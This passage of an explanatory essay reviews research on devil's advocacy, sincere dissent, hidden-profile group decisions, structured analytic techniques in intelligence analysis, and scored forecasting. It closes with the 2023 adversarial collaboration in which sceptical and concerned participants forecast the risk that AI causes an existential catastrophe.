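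Some early experiments used no live critic. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people planned a strategy for a company described in a business case. Some received only an expert's analysis, while others received a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry treatment, on paper or on videotape. Such experiments had produced conflicting results.

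In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in live groups of MBA students working on a business case. For the first two methods, they split each group in half. One half wrote recommendations and listed the assumptions behind them. The other half attacked these in devil's advocacy, or wrote a counter-plan in dialectical inquiry, and the two halves then worked out a joint answer. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to go on working together.

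Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the reason by comparing each group's work with the average of its members' individual work. Groups that used either method with critics did significantly better than their members' average. Consensus groups did not, so they apparently gained little from working together.

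The evidence is less clear on which of the two methods is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer, whereas the 1986 experiment had favoured dialectical inquiry on assumptions. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a business game. Dialectical inquiry gave them the best long-term position and the highest satisfaction, so a method that uses critics does not always leave people dissatisfied.

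In a 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate's critique than with an expert's recommendation alone, while the advantage of dialectical inquiry was less clear. Reviewers have cited his work for opposite conclusions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite it as evidence that artificial dissent raises the quality of group decisions. Hastie (2011), in *Group Processes in Intelligence Analysis*, cites it, along with the 1986 experiment, for the view that assigned advocates have not produced consistent improvements. A systematic review by Coulthart, in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, is closer to the first view, finding moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. Most of these results suggest that some organised criticism is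 better than none, but they don't show how large a gain to expect.

The experiments also provide less evidence about a lone devil's advocate than the name suggests. In the 1986 experiment, half the group did the criticising, whereas the CIA's 1975 compromise would have appointed one officer. In *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from their 2015 book, Sunstein and Hastie argue that even an artificial role can improve decisions substantially if more than one person has it. They write that red teams are more effective than a single advocate "according to existing research". That claim warrants caution, because Hastie had written four years earlier that there seemed to be no scientific evaluations of red teams.

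### The same arguments from a sincere dissenter

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth had long doubted that assigned dissent could imitate sincere dissent. She describes her two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). She began the first in 1998 with three graduate students at Berkeley. Participants in groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose one of eight levels of compensation, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier tests that people would favour a low award, and every participant chose less than $150,000.

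All the messages participants read from the other three people were scripted. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third agreed with some participants but argued for high compensation with others, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments, so any difference in their effects had to come from what participants believed about the person making them.

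Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these and recorded whether each was the person's own idea or a paraphrase of what they had read, and which side it supported. People who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original position.

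Nemeth concludes that devil's advocacy appears to do the reverse of what it should. Her results support a narrower conclusion, because she compares the advocate with the sincere dissenter and does not report whether people defended their view more after hearing an advocate than after hearing no dissent. Even so, her results suggest that when managers use a devil's advocate to reaffirm a group's confidence, as the CIA proposes, the group may become more confident without having examined the other side.

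One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the advocate really thought. The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore varied what participants knew about the advocate's own view. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same dissenting comments in every group. The researchers then asked participants for as many solutions as they could think of.

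| What participants knew about the dissenter | Result |
|---|---|
| She sincerely disagreed, and nobody had asked her to | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| She was a devil's advocate whose own opinion was unknown | No such gain |
| She was a devil's advocate who really agreed with the majority | No such gain |
| She was a devil's advocate who really believed what she argued | No such gain |

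Telling the group the advocate's real opinion therefore changed nothing. In the first and last rows of the table, the dissenter typed the same words and participants knew she believed them. The only difference was that in the last row someone had asked her to dissent.

Nemeth suggests that people see little point in engaging with someone who is playing a part, because they cannot persuade that person to change position. Sunstein and Hastie add that an assigned advocate has little to gain from winning and often lets the majority refute the argument. This weak incentive cannot explain Nemeth's results, because her advocates used a fixed script, but it would make an assigned advocate even less effective in a real meeting.

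These findings support Kuperwasser's explanation of the Revision Department's declining influence, and suggest that readers may have discounted its papers even when its officers believed what they wrote. The AMAN major who suspected a Syrian reactor protected himself from ridicule by presenting his sincere view as a kind of *ipcha mistabra*, but the findings suggest that this may also have made his readers think less hard about the idea. Nemeth's experiments cannot explain why officers dismissed V. and the border sentries, who were sincere, because she reports what people thought and proposed after hearing dissent, not whether they changed their minds.

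### Better plans and more original thinking

The two sets of results are compatible. The management researchers measured the quality of a finished plan and compared an assigned critic with no critic. Nemeth measured how many ideas people had and how original they were, and compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. An assigned critic could easily be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also question whether more creative solutions are necessarily better. A group choosing between two options may need to notice a serious flaw rather than produce new ideas.

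The procedures differed too. In the 1986 experiment, the two halves of a group had to agree on a joint answer, so the people who wrote the plan could not ignore the criticism. Nemeth's participants did not have to reach agreement with the advocate and could dismiss the advocate privately. AMAN tries to create the same obligation to address criticism by requiring its Research Division to answer every *ipcha mistabra* paper in writing.

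Nemeth makes an exception for demanding exercises. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she praises the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After its staff decide to buy a stock, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about it. Nemeth calls this about as close to sincere dissent as a procedure can get. This is plausible, but one firm's practice is not experimental evidence. Her second experiment also gives some reason for doubt, because the advocate in it had no effect even when arguing a position they believed.

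### Facts that only one member knows

A dissenter can also help a group by bringing out facts. Before the Hamas attack of October 2023, the border sentries, V. and the head of the Revision Department each had a different part of the evidence. Psychologists call such a problem a hidden profile. Some facts are known to everyone in the group and others to only one member, and the shared facts point to the wrong answer. The group can find the right answer only by combining what its members know.

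In the test that Garold Stasser and William Titus invented in 1985, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 per cent did when the researchers scattered the same information among the members. The result has held up well. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was scattered. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate, but their groups still did worse than if they had guessed.

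Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used the test to find out whether disagreement helps. Groups of three students had to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates, each with ten equally important attributes. Candidate C was clearly the best, but nobody could see this alone:

| Candidate | All the information | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 advantages, 3 disadvantages | 3 advantages, 3 disadvantages |
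| A, B and D, each | 4 advantages, 6 disadvantages | 4 advantages, 2 disadvantages |

All three members read about the same three disadvantages of C, but six of its seven advantages were each known to only one member. For the other candidates, all the members knew the advantages, while the disadvantages were divided among them.

Talking may not be enough to show the group which candidate is best. Suppose each member has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 40 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that all three know has a 78 per cent chance, because the probability that all three fail to mention it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. On average the group will hear 3.2 advantages and 2.4 disadvantages of C, and 3.1 advantages and 2.4 disadvantages of each rival. C, the best candidate, looks almost the same as the others,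 although nobody has hidden anything or argued unfairly.

At this rate, groups would mention about 55 per cent of the facts. The real groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite mentioned 54 per cent. Groups whose members began with different favourites mentioned 71 per cent and talked for 26 minutes instead of 15. If members mention facts often enough for the group to reach 71 per cent, the group hears 4.3 advantages and 2.8 disadvantages of C, compared with 3.7 advantages and 3.4 disadvantages of each rival, so C starts to look better than the others.

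The researchers recorded everyone's preference before the discussion and formed the groups accordingly. The results fit the calculation:

| Group | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Scattered information, everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Scattered information, members disagreed but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
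| Scattered information, members disagreed and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong, because it made the group go through the facts instead of just counting votes. One of the like-minded groups mentioned no facts before choosing. This supports the argument of the Revision Department's former heads that a challenger can be useful without often being right. Disagreement helped much more, however, when a member was right.

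The benefit of disagreement when no member is correct is less certain than the table suggests. If one more of the 28 like-minded groups had chosen C, the difference between 7 and 26 per cent would not have been statistically significant. Stasser and Titus looked for this effect in 1985 and did not find it. Their groups with conflicting information solved the problem 12 per cent of the time, and those without conflict 24 per cent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the 1985 experiment failed because the way it distributed information did not reliably make members disagree.

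Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, tried training instead. He explained to groups why they tend to neglect scattered facts or defend their first preferences, and gave them an exercise that demonstrated the problem. The trained groups discussed more information but did not make better decisions. Disagreement improved decisions in groups without training. Klocke found that success depended on how fairly each member weighed the facts, not on how many facts the group discussed. People can hear a new fact and still give it too little weight, which limits what the calculation can explain.

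### An advocate in a group that already disagrees

Nemeth's experiments compared an assigned advocate with a sincere dissenter, but an organisation may have both. Two German experiments tested them separately and together. In each, the researchers asked people for their preferences, formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They measured how much each group sought information supporting the option it already preferred. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

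The second experiment was about escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. A devil's advocate reduced escalation only in groups whose members had disagreed beforehand.

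An advocate most likely helps by making it easier for people with real doubts to speak. Such doubts are common even on juries, where a wrong decision could send someone to prison. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* cites research on real jurors, some of whom voted with the majority while privately preferring a different verdict. Once someone with a duty to object breaks the appearance of unanimity, others can agree without going first. Greitemeyer and colleagues' result does not prove this, because the advocate could also have helped by giving the discussion more structure.

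If the explanation is right, a devil's advocate would have been more useful to Kennedy in 1961 than to AMAN in 2023. Several people around Kennedy already doubted the Bay of Pigs plan and needed a reason to say so, whereas an advocate at AMAN had few doubters to encourage. A leader can find out whether a group has doubters by asking members for their opinions privately before the discussion starts, as the experimenters did.

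Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions in a hidden profile than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. They expect a smaller benefit when the facts everyone knows point more strongly to the wrong answer, and they recommend the method only for teams already used to critical argument. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, a study of student groups, likewise found that dissent improved people's thinking more in groups with an accepting climate.

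Friction may matter more in organisations whose members work together for years. Rice Business describes research in which strategic disagreement among senior managers was associated with worse decisions and worse company performance. The researchers attribute this to damaged relationships, in which each side withdraws and stops listening. Managers of failing companies may also have more to disagree about, so poor performance could cause some of the disagreement. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that more conflict is always better. Experiments on students who part after an hour would be unlikely to reveal this kind of harm.

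### Students and career analysts

Most of these results come from people with little at stake. The students who chose a pilot were 24 years old on average and earned €9 for a session of about 100 minutes. The experimenters took the papers away before the discussion, so the students had to remember what they had read. They also knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that each group member had information the others lacked.

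The use of student participants is probably not the main weakness. *Productive conflict in group decision making* studied working employees and managers and got a similar result on sincere dissent. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) also tested the management methods on fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning, and followed them over time.

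The analysts' situation is harder to reproduce in an experiment. Hastie points out that an adversary may be trying to deceive them, that policymakers may want a particular answer, and that analysts may never learn whether they were right. The work is also spread across many agencies. He quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who objected to blaming the Iraq failure on groupthink in Janis's sense because individuals did much of the work and the groups were large and kept changing. An experiment on a group of three therefore covers only part of what went wrong.

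The hidden-profile result probably applies to analysts anyway. Many researchers have repeated it, and the arithmetic behind it does not depend on age or training. Hastie writes that widely scattered information is normal in intelligence work. Analysts may do worse than the students, who sat in the same room and knew they had different facts. V. and the head of the Revision Department had neither advantage. But analysts have months instead of minutes and can search one another's files, as Colonel Kashi did when he looked for reports of anti-ship missiles.

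Nemeth's finding that an advocate makes people defend their first view is a weaker basis for advice to an intelligence agency. It comes from one experiment that measured thoughts rather than decisions, and there appears to be no large, preregistered replication. The effect could be stronger in analysts who have defended a judgment for years, or weaker in people whose job is to consider alternatives. Newer studies, such as *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), often give the critic's role to a language model, so they don't settle whether human advocates have this effect.

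Short experiments with strangers also cannot show what happens when the same office objects year after year. People may learn to ignore it, or its past successes may make them listen to it more than they would to a student assigned to dissent. Hastie thinks assigning group members to argue for different options works best when they swap roles several times and have practised. A permanent devil's advocate gets plenty of practice but never swaps roles, so the analysts it criticises don't learn what it is like to argue the other side.

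## Tests of structured analytic techniques on analysts

When Congress wrote alternative analysis into law in 2004, researchers had hardly tested whether written techniques improve an analyst's judgments. Artner and colleagues list the few relevant experiments from that period, which had mixed results. In 2000, one trial at military intelligence centres found that structured hypothesis testing made analysts markedly more accurate, but another found little effect. In 2004, the Mitre Corporation found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only among people who were not intelligence professionals. Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of the technique reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible outcomes rather than to predict which one will happen.

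Agencies adopted the techniques mainly because they seemed sensible. Richards Heuer, the former CIA officer who devised analysis of competing hypotheses, said in 2009 that no part of the intelligence agencies had the authority or resources to test such methods systematically. That year the CIA's guide said his method "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the guide cited no evidence for this.

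### RAND's review of finished reports

Artner and colleagues, working for the research organisation RAND, read 63 intelligence papers and noted which ones used a structured technique:

| Papers | Number read | Number using a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 on four issues | 20 | 8 |

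The study compared the papers with the standards in Directive 203. The 18 that used a structured technique generally covered more possible outcomes and separated assumptions from judgments more clearly. The others often showed deep expertise but tended to predict only one outcome, that current trends would continue.

This is weak evidence that the techniques work. Most of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, which almost by definition lead a paper to discuss more outcomes. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for questions that were already open. The reviewers did not check whether any of the papers proved accurate, and they thought the sample was too small to represent the agencies' work.

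One CIA paper used a key assumptions check. It identified four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgment and, for each one, set out the evidence for and against it and considered what would follow if that assumption were wrong. The reviewers thought this useful for specialists but unsuitable for a senior official who wanted one forecast. Another paper presented a Team A/Team B debate but did not say whether the analysts really disagreed. Readers had good reason to want to know this, given the experiments on assigned and sincere dissent.

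For *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at an American agency and found that one in three never used structured analytic techniques. Analysts often told RAND that the techniques took too long, but Coulthart found no significant link between time pressure and use. Training and a belief in the techniques' value were better predictors.

### Experiments on competing hypotheses

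Mandel and colleagues ran the most direct test of analysis of competing hypotheses, with 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to learn the technique and apply it to a problem. The other half could use any approach and received the training afterwards.

The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a man from an invented region belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common twelve characteristics were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had. They were told to assume he had answered truthfully.

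Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. The Conda made up 30 per cent of the population and the Dengo 45 per cent, so the odds that the man was Conda rather than Dengo started at 2 to 3. He spoke Zimban, as did 75 per cent of the Conda and 25 per cent of the Dengo, which tripled the odds to 2 to 1. The other eleven clues lowered them to about 3 to 2. This calculation treats the clues as independent and gives final probabilities of 46 per cent for the Conda, 31 for the Dengo, 15 for the Bango and 8 for the Acanda.

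Analysts who used the technique missed these probabilities by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the technique made analysts less accurate, but it gives no sign of a benefit. The technique did not help analysts rank the tribes either.

Both groups also gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent. The average total was 177 per cent with the technique and 154 per cent without it.

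The technique did help analysts recognise which clues were useful. Their ratings of the twelve clues correlated at 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But they did not use this knowledge to make better probability estimates. One likely reason is the technique's scoring rule, which counts only the evidence against each hypothesis. A hypothesis with four strong points for it and one against would rank below a hypothesis with almost no evidence either way.

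*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises a second analysis of the same 50 people. Of the analysts who were free to choose their approach, 80 per cent drew up a similar matrix anyway. Most of those trained in the technique broke its rule by also counting supporting evidence. The experiment was therefore a fair test of training analysts in the technique, but not of following it exactly.

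Researchers have also tested the technique, or parts of it, on other people:

| Participants | Task | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 191 law students | Investigate a suspect who appeared guilty | Choice of questions and belief in guilt | No difference between people trained in the technique and people told about bias |
| 161 university students and staff | Choose between two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence | Reliance on supporting evidence alone | The technique's usual matrix did not reduce it |
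| 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets | Four similar problems, all in the usual matrix | Use of evidence for and against, and response to its credibility | Most weighed both sides without training in the technique |
| American online workers with degrees | Written analytic problems | Quality of reasoning | A flexible tool, TRACE, did better than a fixed sequence of steps or no technique |

Dhami and colleagues designed the task for the 161 students and staff so that people's choices would show how they reasoned. With strong evidence counted double, hypothesis A had 9 points for it and 10 against, while hypothesis B had 6 for and 4 against. People who considered only the supporting evidence would choose A, and people who considered the opposing evidence, or both kinds, would choose B.

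When the matrix had hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, as the technique prescribes, 62 per cent of participants chose A. With hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns, 39 per cent did. Among people who read the same information as text, 67 per cent chose A. Putting each hypothesis in a row may make it easier to consider all the evidence on it before moving to the next. This result comes from a single problem, so it needs repeating before agencies redesign their forms.

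Two-thirds of the Dutch participants weighed evidence on both sides, and 98 per cent of those changed their answer when they learned that the evidence for it came from less credible sources. Only a third of the nine participants who considered just the evidence against each hypothesis changed theirs, although the technique tells people to reason that way. The researchers had also already marked the evidence as consistent or inconsistent with the hypotheses. Analysts of Iraq's aluminium tubes had to make that judgment themselves, and bias could easily have affected it.

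A 2020 test of TRACE by its own developers suggests that analysts may benefit from tools they can use in any order, but the test measured the quality of reasoning, not accuracy. Dhami and colleagues object that developers of such applications include parts of analysis of competing hypotheses without questioning whether those parts help.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues also tried correcting the British analysts' answers after collecting them. First they adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. For example, if an analyst's answers were 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which total 120, they subtracted 5 points from each. This reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15, and almost eliminated the difference between the groups. They then averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 9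 points, 61 per cent below the original figure. Averaging the answers of just three analysts achieved much of the gain.

Even after correction and averaging, the analysts' combined answer was hardly closer to the correct probabilities than the tribes' shares of the population, which the analysts had been given. Someone who ignored all twelve clues and repeated those shares would have missed the correct probabilities by an average of about 10 points, and someone who gave each tribe 25 per cent would have missed by about 13.

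A similar caution applies here, because averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers did. Much of the gain came from cancelling out extreme answers. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts did have some knowledge. An agency could use this method cheaply if its analysts gave numerical probabilities before hearing one another's.

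### Reviews of the techniques

Coulthart's systematic review covered twelve techniques and drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy, analysis of competing hypotheses and brainstorming. He also found that conflict tended to improve analysis, that face-to-face collaboration made people less creative, and that weighing evidence seemed more important than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. A small experiment with 21 graduate students supported the findings on collaboration and weighing evidence.

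Mandel and colleagues reject the favourable verdict on analysis of competing hypotheses. Earlier experiments on the technique were often very small or lacked a suitable control group, and almost none measured accuracy. Coulthart's own finding about weighing evidence also counts against the technique's scoring rule. Reviewers who revisited the question in 2023 found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but not for analysis of competing hypotheses. They also found that practitioners still valued structured techniques, though not as a substitute for expertise.

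The newer evidence is more convincing because it includes randomised trials that measured accuracy. It is still thin, since a few researchers produced much of it and two of the papers describe the same 50 analysts. Whether the evidence supports brainstorming also depends on how groups do it. If meeting face to face makes people less creative, members should write down their ideas separately before discussing them.

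### Assumptions checks and premortems

No controlled experiment appears to have tested the key assumptions check on its own. None of the earlier experiments listed by Artner and colleagues did so, and it is not one of the three techniques for which Coulthart found good evidence. The case for it rests on past failures in which a false premise went unquestioned, such as the search for the Washington sniper, and on reviewers' opinions of papers that used it.

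Researchers could test the key assumptions check by giving two groups of analysts the same file, with some true premises and one false one, and asking only one group to do the check. The check should count as a success only if it lowers confidence in the false premise more than in the true ones, because doubting every premise equally would not help analysts find the error.

Experiments on premortems also don't show whether the technique improves judgment. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other kinds of criticism did, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. But people can also lose confidence in a good plan.

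In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave fuller explanations of an imagined event when they treated it as certain instead of possible. Whether the event was set in the past or the future mattered much less. Asking a group to assume that its plan has definitely failed may therefore produce more reasons than asking what could go wrong. The experiment did not test whether those reasons would help improve a real plan.

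### Overcorrection and noise

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock set out the main theoretical criticism of structured techniques in 2018. They argued that these treat each bias as something to reduce, although most biases have an opposite. Analysts can be overconfident or underconfident, and can cling to an old belief or abandon it too readily, so warning them against one error may push them into the other.

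Techniques that lower analysts' confidence can therefore make forecasts worse if the analysts are already underconfident. After the Iraq estimate, reformers worried mostly about overconfidence, but when Mandel and Alan Barnes examined real strategic forecasts in 2014, they found that analysts had been underconfident. If events that analysts rate as 70 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time, a warning that lowers their estimates to 60 per cent makes the forecasts worse. Michael Morell's deliberately low estimate in the bin Laden case may have been an overcorrection of this kind.

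Chang and his colleagues also argued that splitting a judgment into steps can add noise, meaning random differences between the judgments of people who have the same evidence. In analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts must decide which evidence to include, what "consistent" means and how strong each inconsistency is. One analyst may ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, while another asks the different question of how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence.

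An example adapted from Mandel and colleagues shows how this can reverse a conclusion. Two analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against hypothesis B. Both mark each of the five items as −1, so A scores −5. One analyst marks each of the three stronger items as −2, so B scores −6 and A looks more likely. The other reserves −2 for extreme cases and marks each of the three as −1, so B scores −3 and looks more likely.

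More steps create more opportunities for such differences, and the British analysts followed eight. If two people handled each step the same way nine times out of ten, independently of the other steps, they would agree on all eight only about 43 per cent of the time. Not every disagreement would change the conclusion, though, and some random errors would cancel out. Agencies could test whether a particular technique adds noise by giving several analysts the same problem and comparing the spread of their answers with and without the technique.

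### The case for a written record

Defenders reply that the techniques have aims besides accuracy. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), which excerpts a textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, presents them as a way to open an analyst's thinking to review. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that a written record helps an organisation compare and revise its assessments as events develop, even if the gain in accuracy is small. He also says the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, but that is a claim about accuracy and needs separate evidence.

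A written record of analysts' reasoning can be useful. A list of the premises behind the 2002 estimate on Iraq, for example, would have given outsiders something specific to dispute. But the techniques do not always produce an accurate record. Most of the British analysts trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses also used supporting evidence, so a tally of inconsistencies alone would not have shown how they reached their conclusions. In RAND's 2013 sample, most papers with scenarios did not explain how the scenarios were developed.

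Mandel and colleagues report that intelligence professionals often think they have nothing to lose by using the techniques. Their experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the trained group's probabilities were no more accurate than the untrained group's and tended to be less coherent. The techniques also take time, so a key assumptions check that lasts an hour or two needs much less evidence to justify it than a course and an eight-step procedure.

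### Scored forecasting

Agencies could also measure accuracy directly by asking analysts for probabilities and comparing them with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome is recorded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

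If an analyst gives an event an 80 per cent chance, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it does not. An analyst who gives 80 per cent to ten events, eight of which happen, averages 0.16. An analyst who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The score is best, on average, when forecasters give their honest estimates. For events that happen 80 per cent of the time, forecasts of 80 per cent average 0.16, which is better than the 0.17 for forecasts of 70 per cent and the 0.20 for forecasts of 60 per cent. Overconfident forecasts also score worse. An agency that kept such scores could learn whether its analysts were overconfident or underconfident before trying to correct them. Mandel and Barnes found that they could remove much of the underconfidence in the forecasts they studied by making the probabilities more extreme.

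American intelligence agencies have experimented with a classified prediction market, in which analysts forecast events and can see the group's combined estimate. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported in 2018 that its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from conventional analysis. Mandel and colleagues cited this as a promising example. But in a later comment, Mandel (2019) advised readers to be somewhat sceptical about whether the market had outperformed ordinary analysis and whether combining many opinions explained any advantage. His doubts carry more weight because he generally favours such methods.

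Scoring works less well for rare disasters. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a major attack occurs in one of 100 three-month periods. An analyst who always puts the chance at zero scores 0.010, where lower is better. A second analyst normally says 5 per cent but raises the estimate to 40 per cent before the attack, and scores 0.006. The second analyst's warning could save many lives, yet the scores differ by only 0.004. An analyst who said 5 per cent every time would score about 0.012, worse than the one who always said zero. An office like Israel's Revision Department could therefore look useless on an average score even if its rare warnings were valuable.

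Forecasters also need questions with clear answers and deadlines, such as "Will Hamas attack an Israeli village before 31 December?" rather than "Is Hamas deterred?", so that their forecasts can be scored. A key assumptions check or a set of scenarios may help by identifying events that would count for or against a judgment. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) proposes using forecasting alongside existing techniques, such as scenario planning and red team analysis, rather than in place of them.

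Their proposal is promising, but it doesn't test whether the combination works. An agency could test this fairly easily by giving the same forecasting questions to analysts working with and without a technique, then comparing their scores over a year or two. It would also have to record how many hours each group spent, because extra time alone might improve the forecasts.

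## Joint studies by opponents in the debate over AI

Scored forecasts can help settle an argument only if both sides have answered the same questions. Opponents in the debate over AI often haven't, but in an adversarial collaboration they have to agree on the questions first.

### Where the method comes from

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) proposed the method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* after a dispute between the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman. They disagreed about the conjunction effect, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. For example, people who read about a politically active woman may think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

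Hertwig believed the effect would disappear if researchers asked about numbers of women instead of probabilities. He also thought some people had read "bank tellers and feminists" as covering anyone who was either, and he suggested clearer wordings. The two men agreed on experiments to test his predictions and ran them with an arbiter. They believed the method was new, but acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Edwin Locke had already used it with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

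*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises the usual rules for joint studies by opponents. Each side must first show that it can describe the other's view fairly, and the two sides must then agree on what evidence would count. A neutral umpire often enforces these rules.

People who have taken part in joint studies seldom describe a clear winner. In a survey in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Opponents may also agree on a test for which every theory makes a prediction but which concerns only a side issue, according to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which describes part of a joint study of rival theories of consciousness.

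### The 2023 study of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration after an ordinary debate had failed to resolve a disagreement over the risk from AI. In 2022 it had run a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

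The follow-up, in April and May 2023, was smaller and more intensive. The institute recruited eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent, and eleven "concerned" participants whom it expected to put it above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved the specialists in the concerned group. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

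Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues defined a crux as a question whose answer would change someone's forecast, even if it might push the groups further apart. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

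Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was for each question, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated what each person's forecast of a catastrophe should be if the answer was no.

The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned group. They also had extra reading that made the case for concern and could question experts on AI risk, while the concerned group had no equivalent programme. The study was therefore a more thorough test of whether good arguments could persuade the sceptics than of whether they could persuade the concerned group.

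The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12, though the sceptics' average fell slightly. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25 per cent to 20, but the discussions probably caused little of this. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention that governments and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

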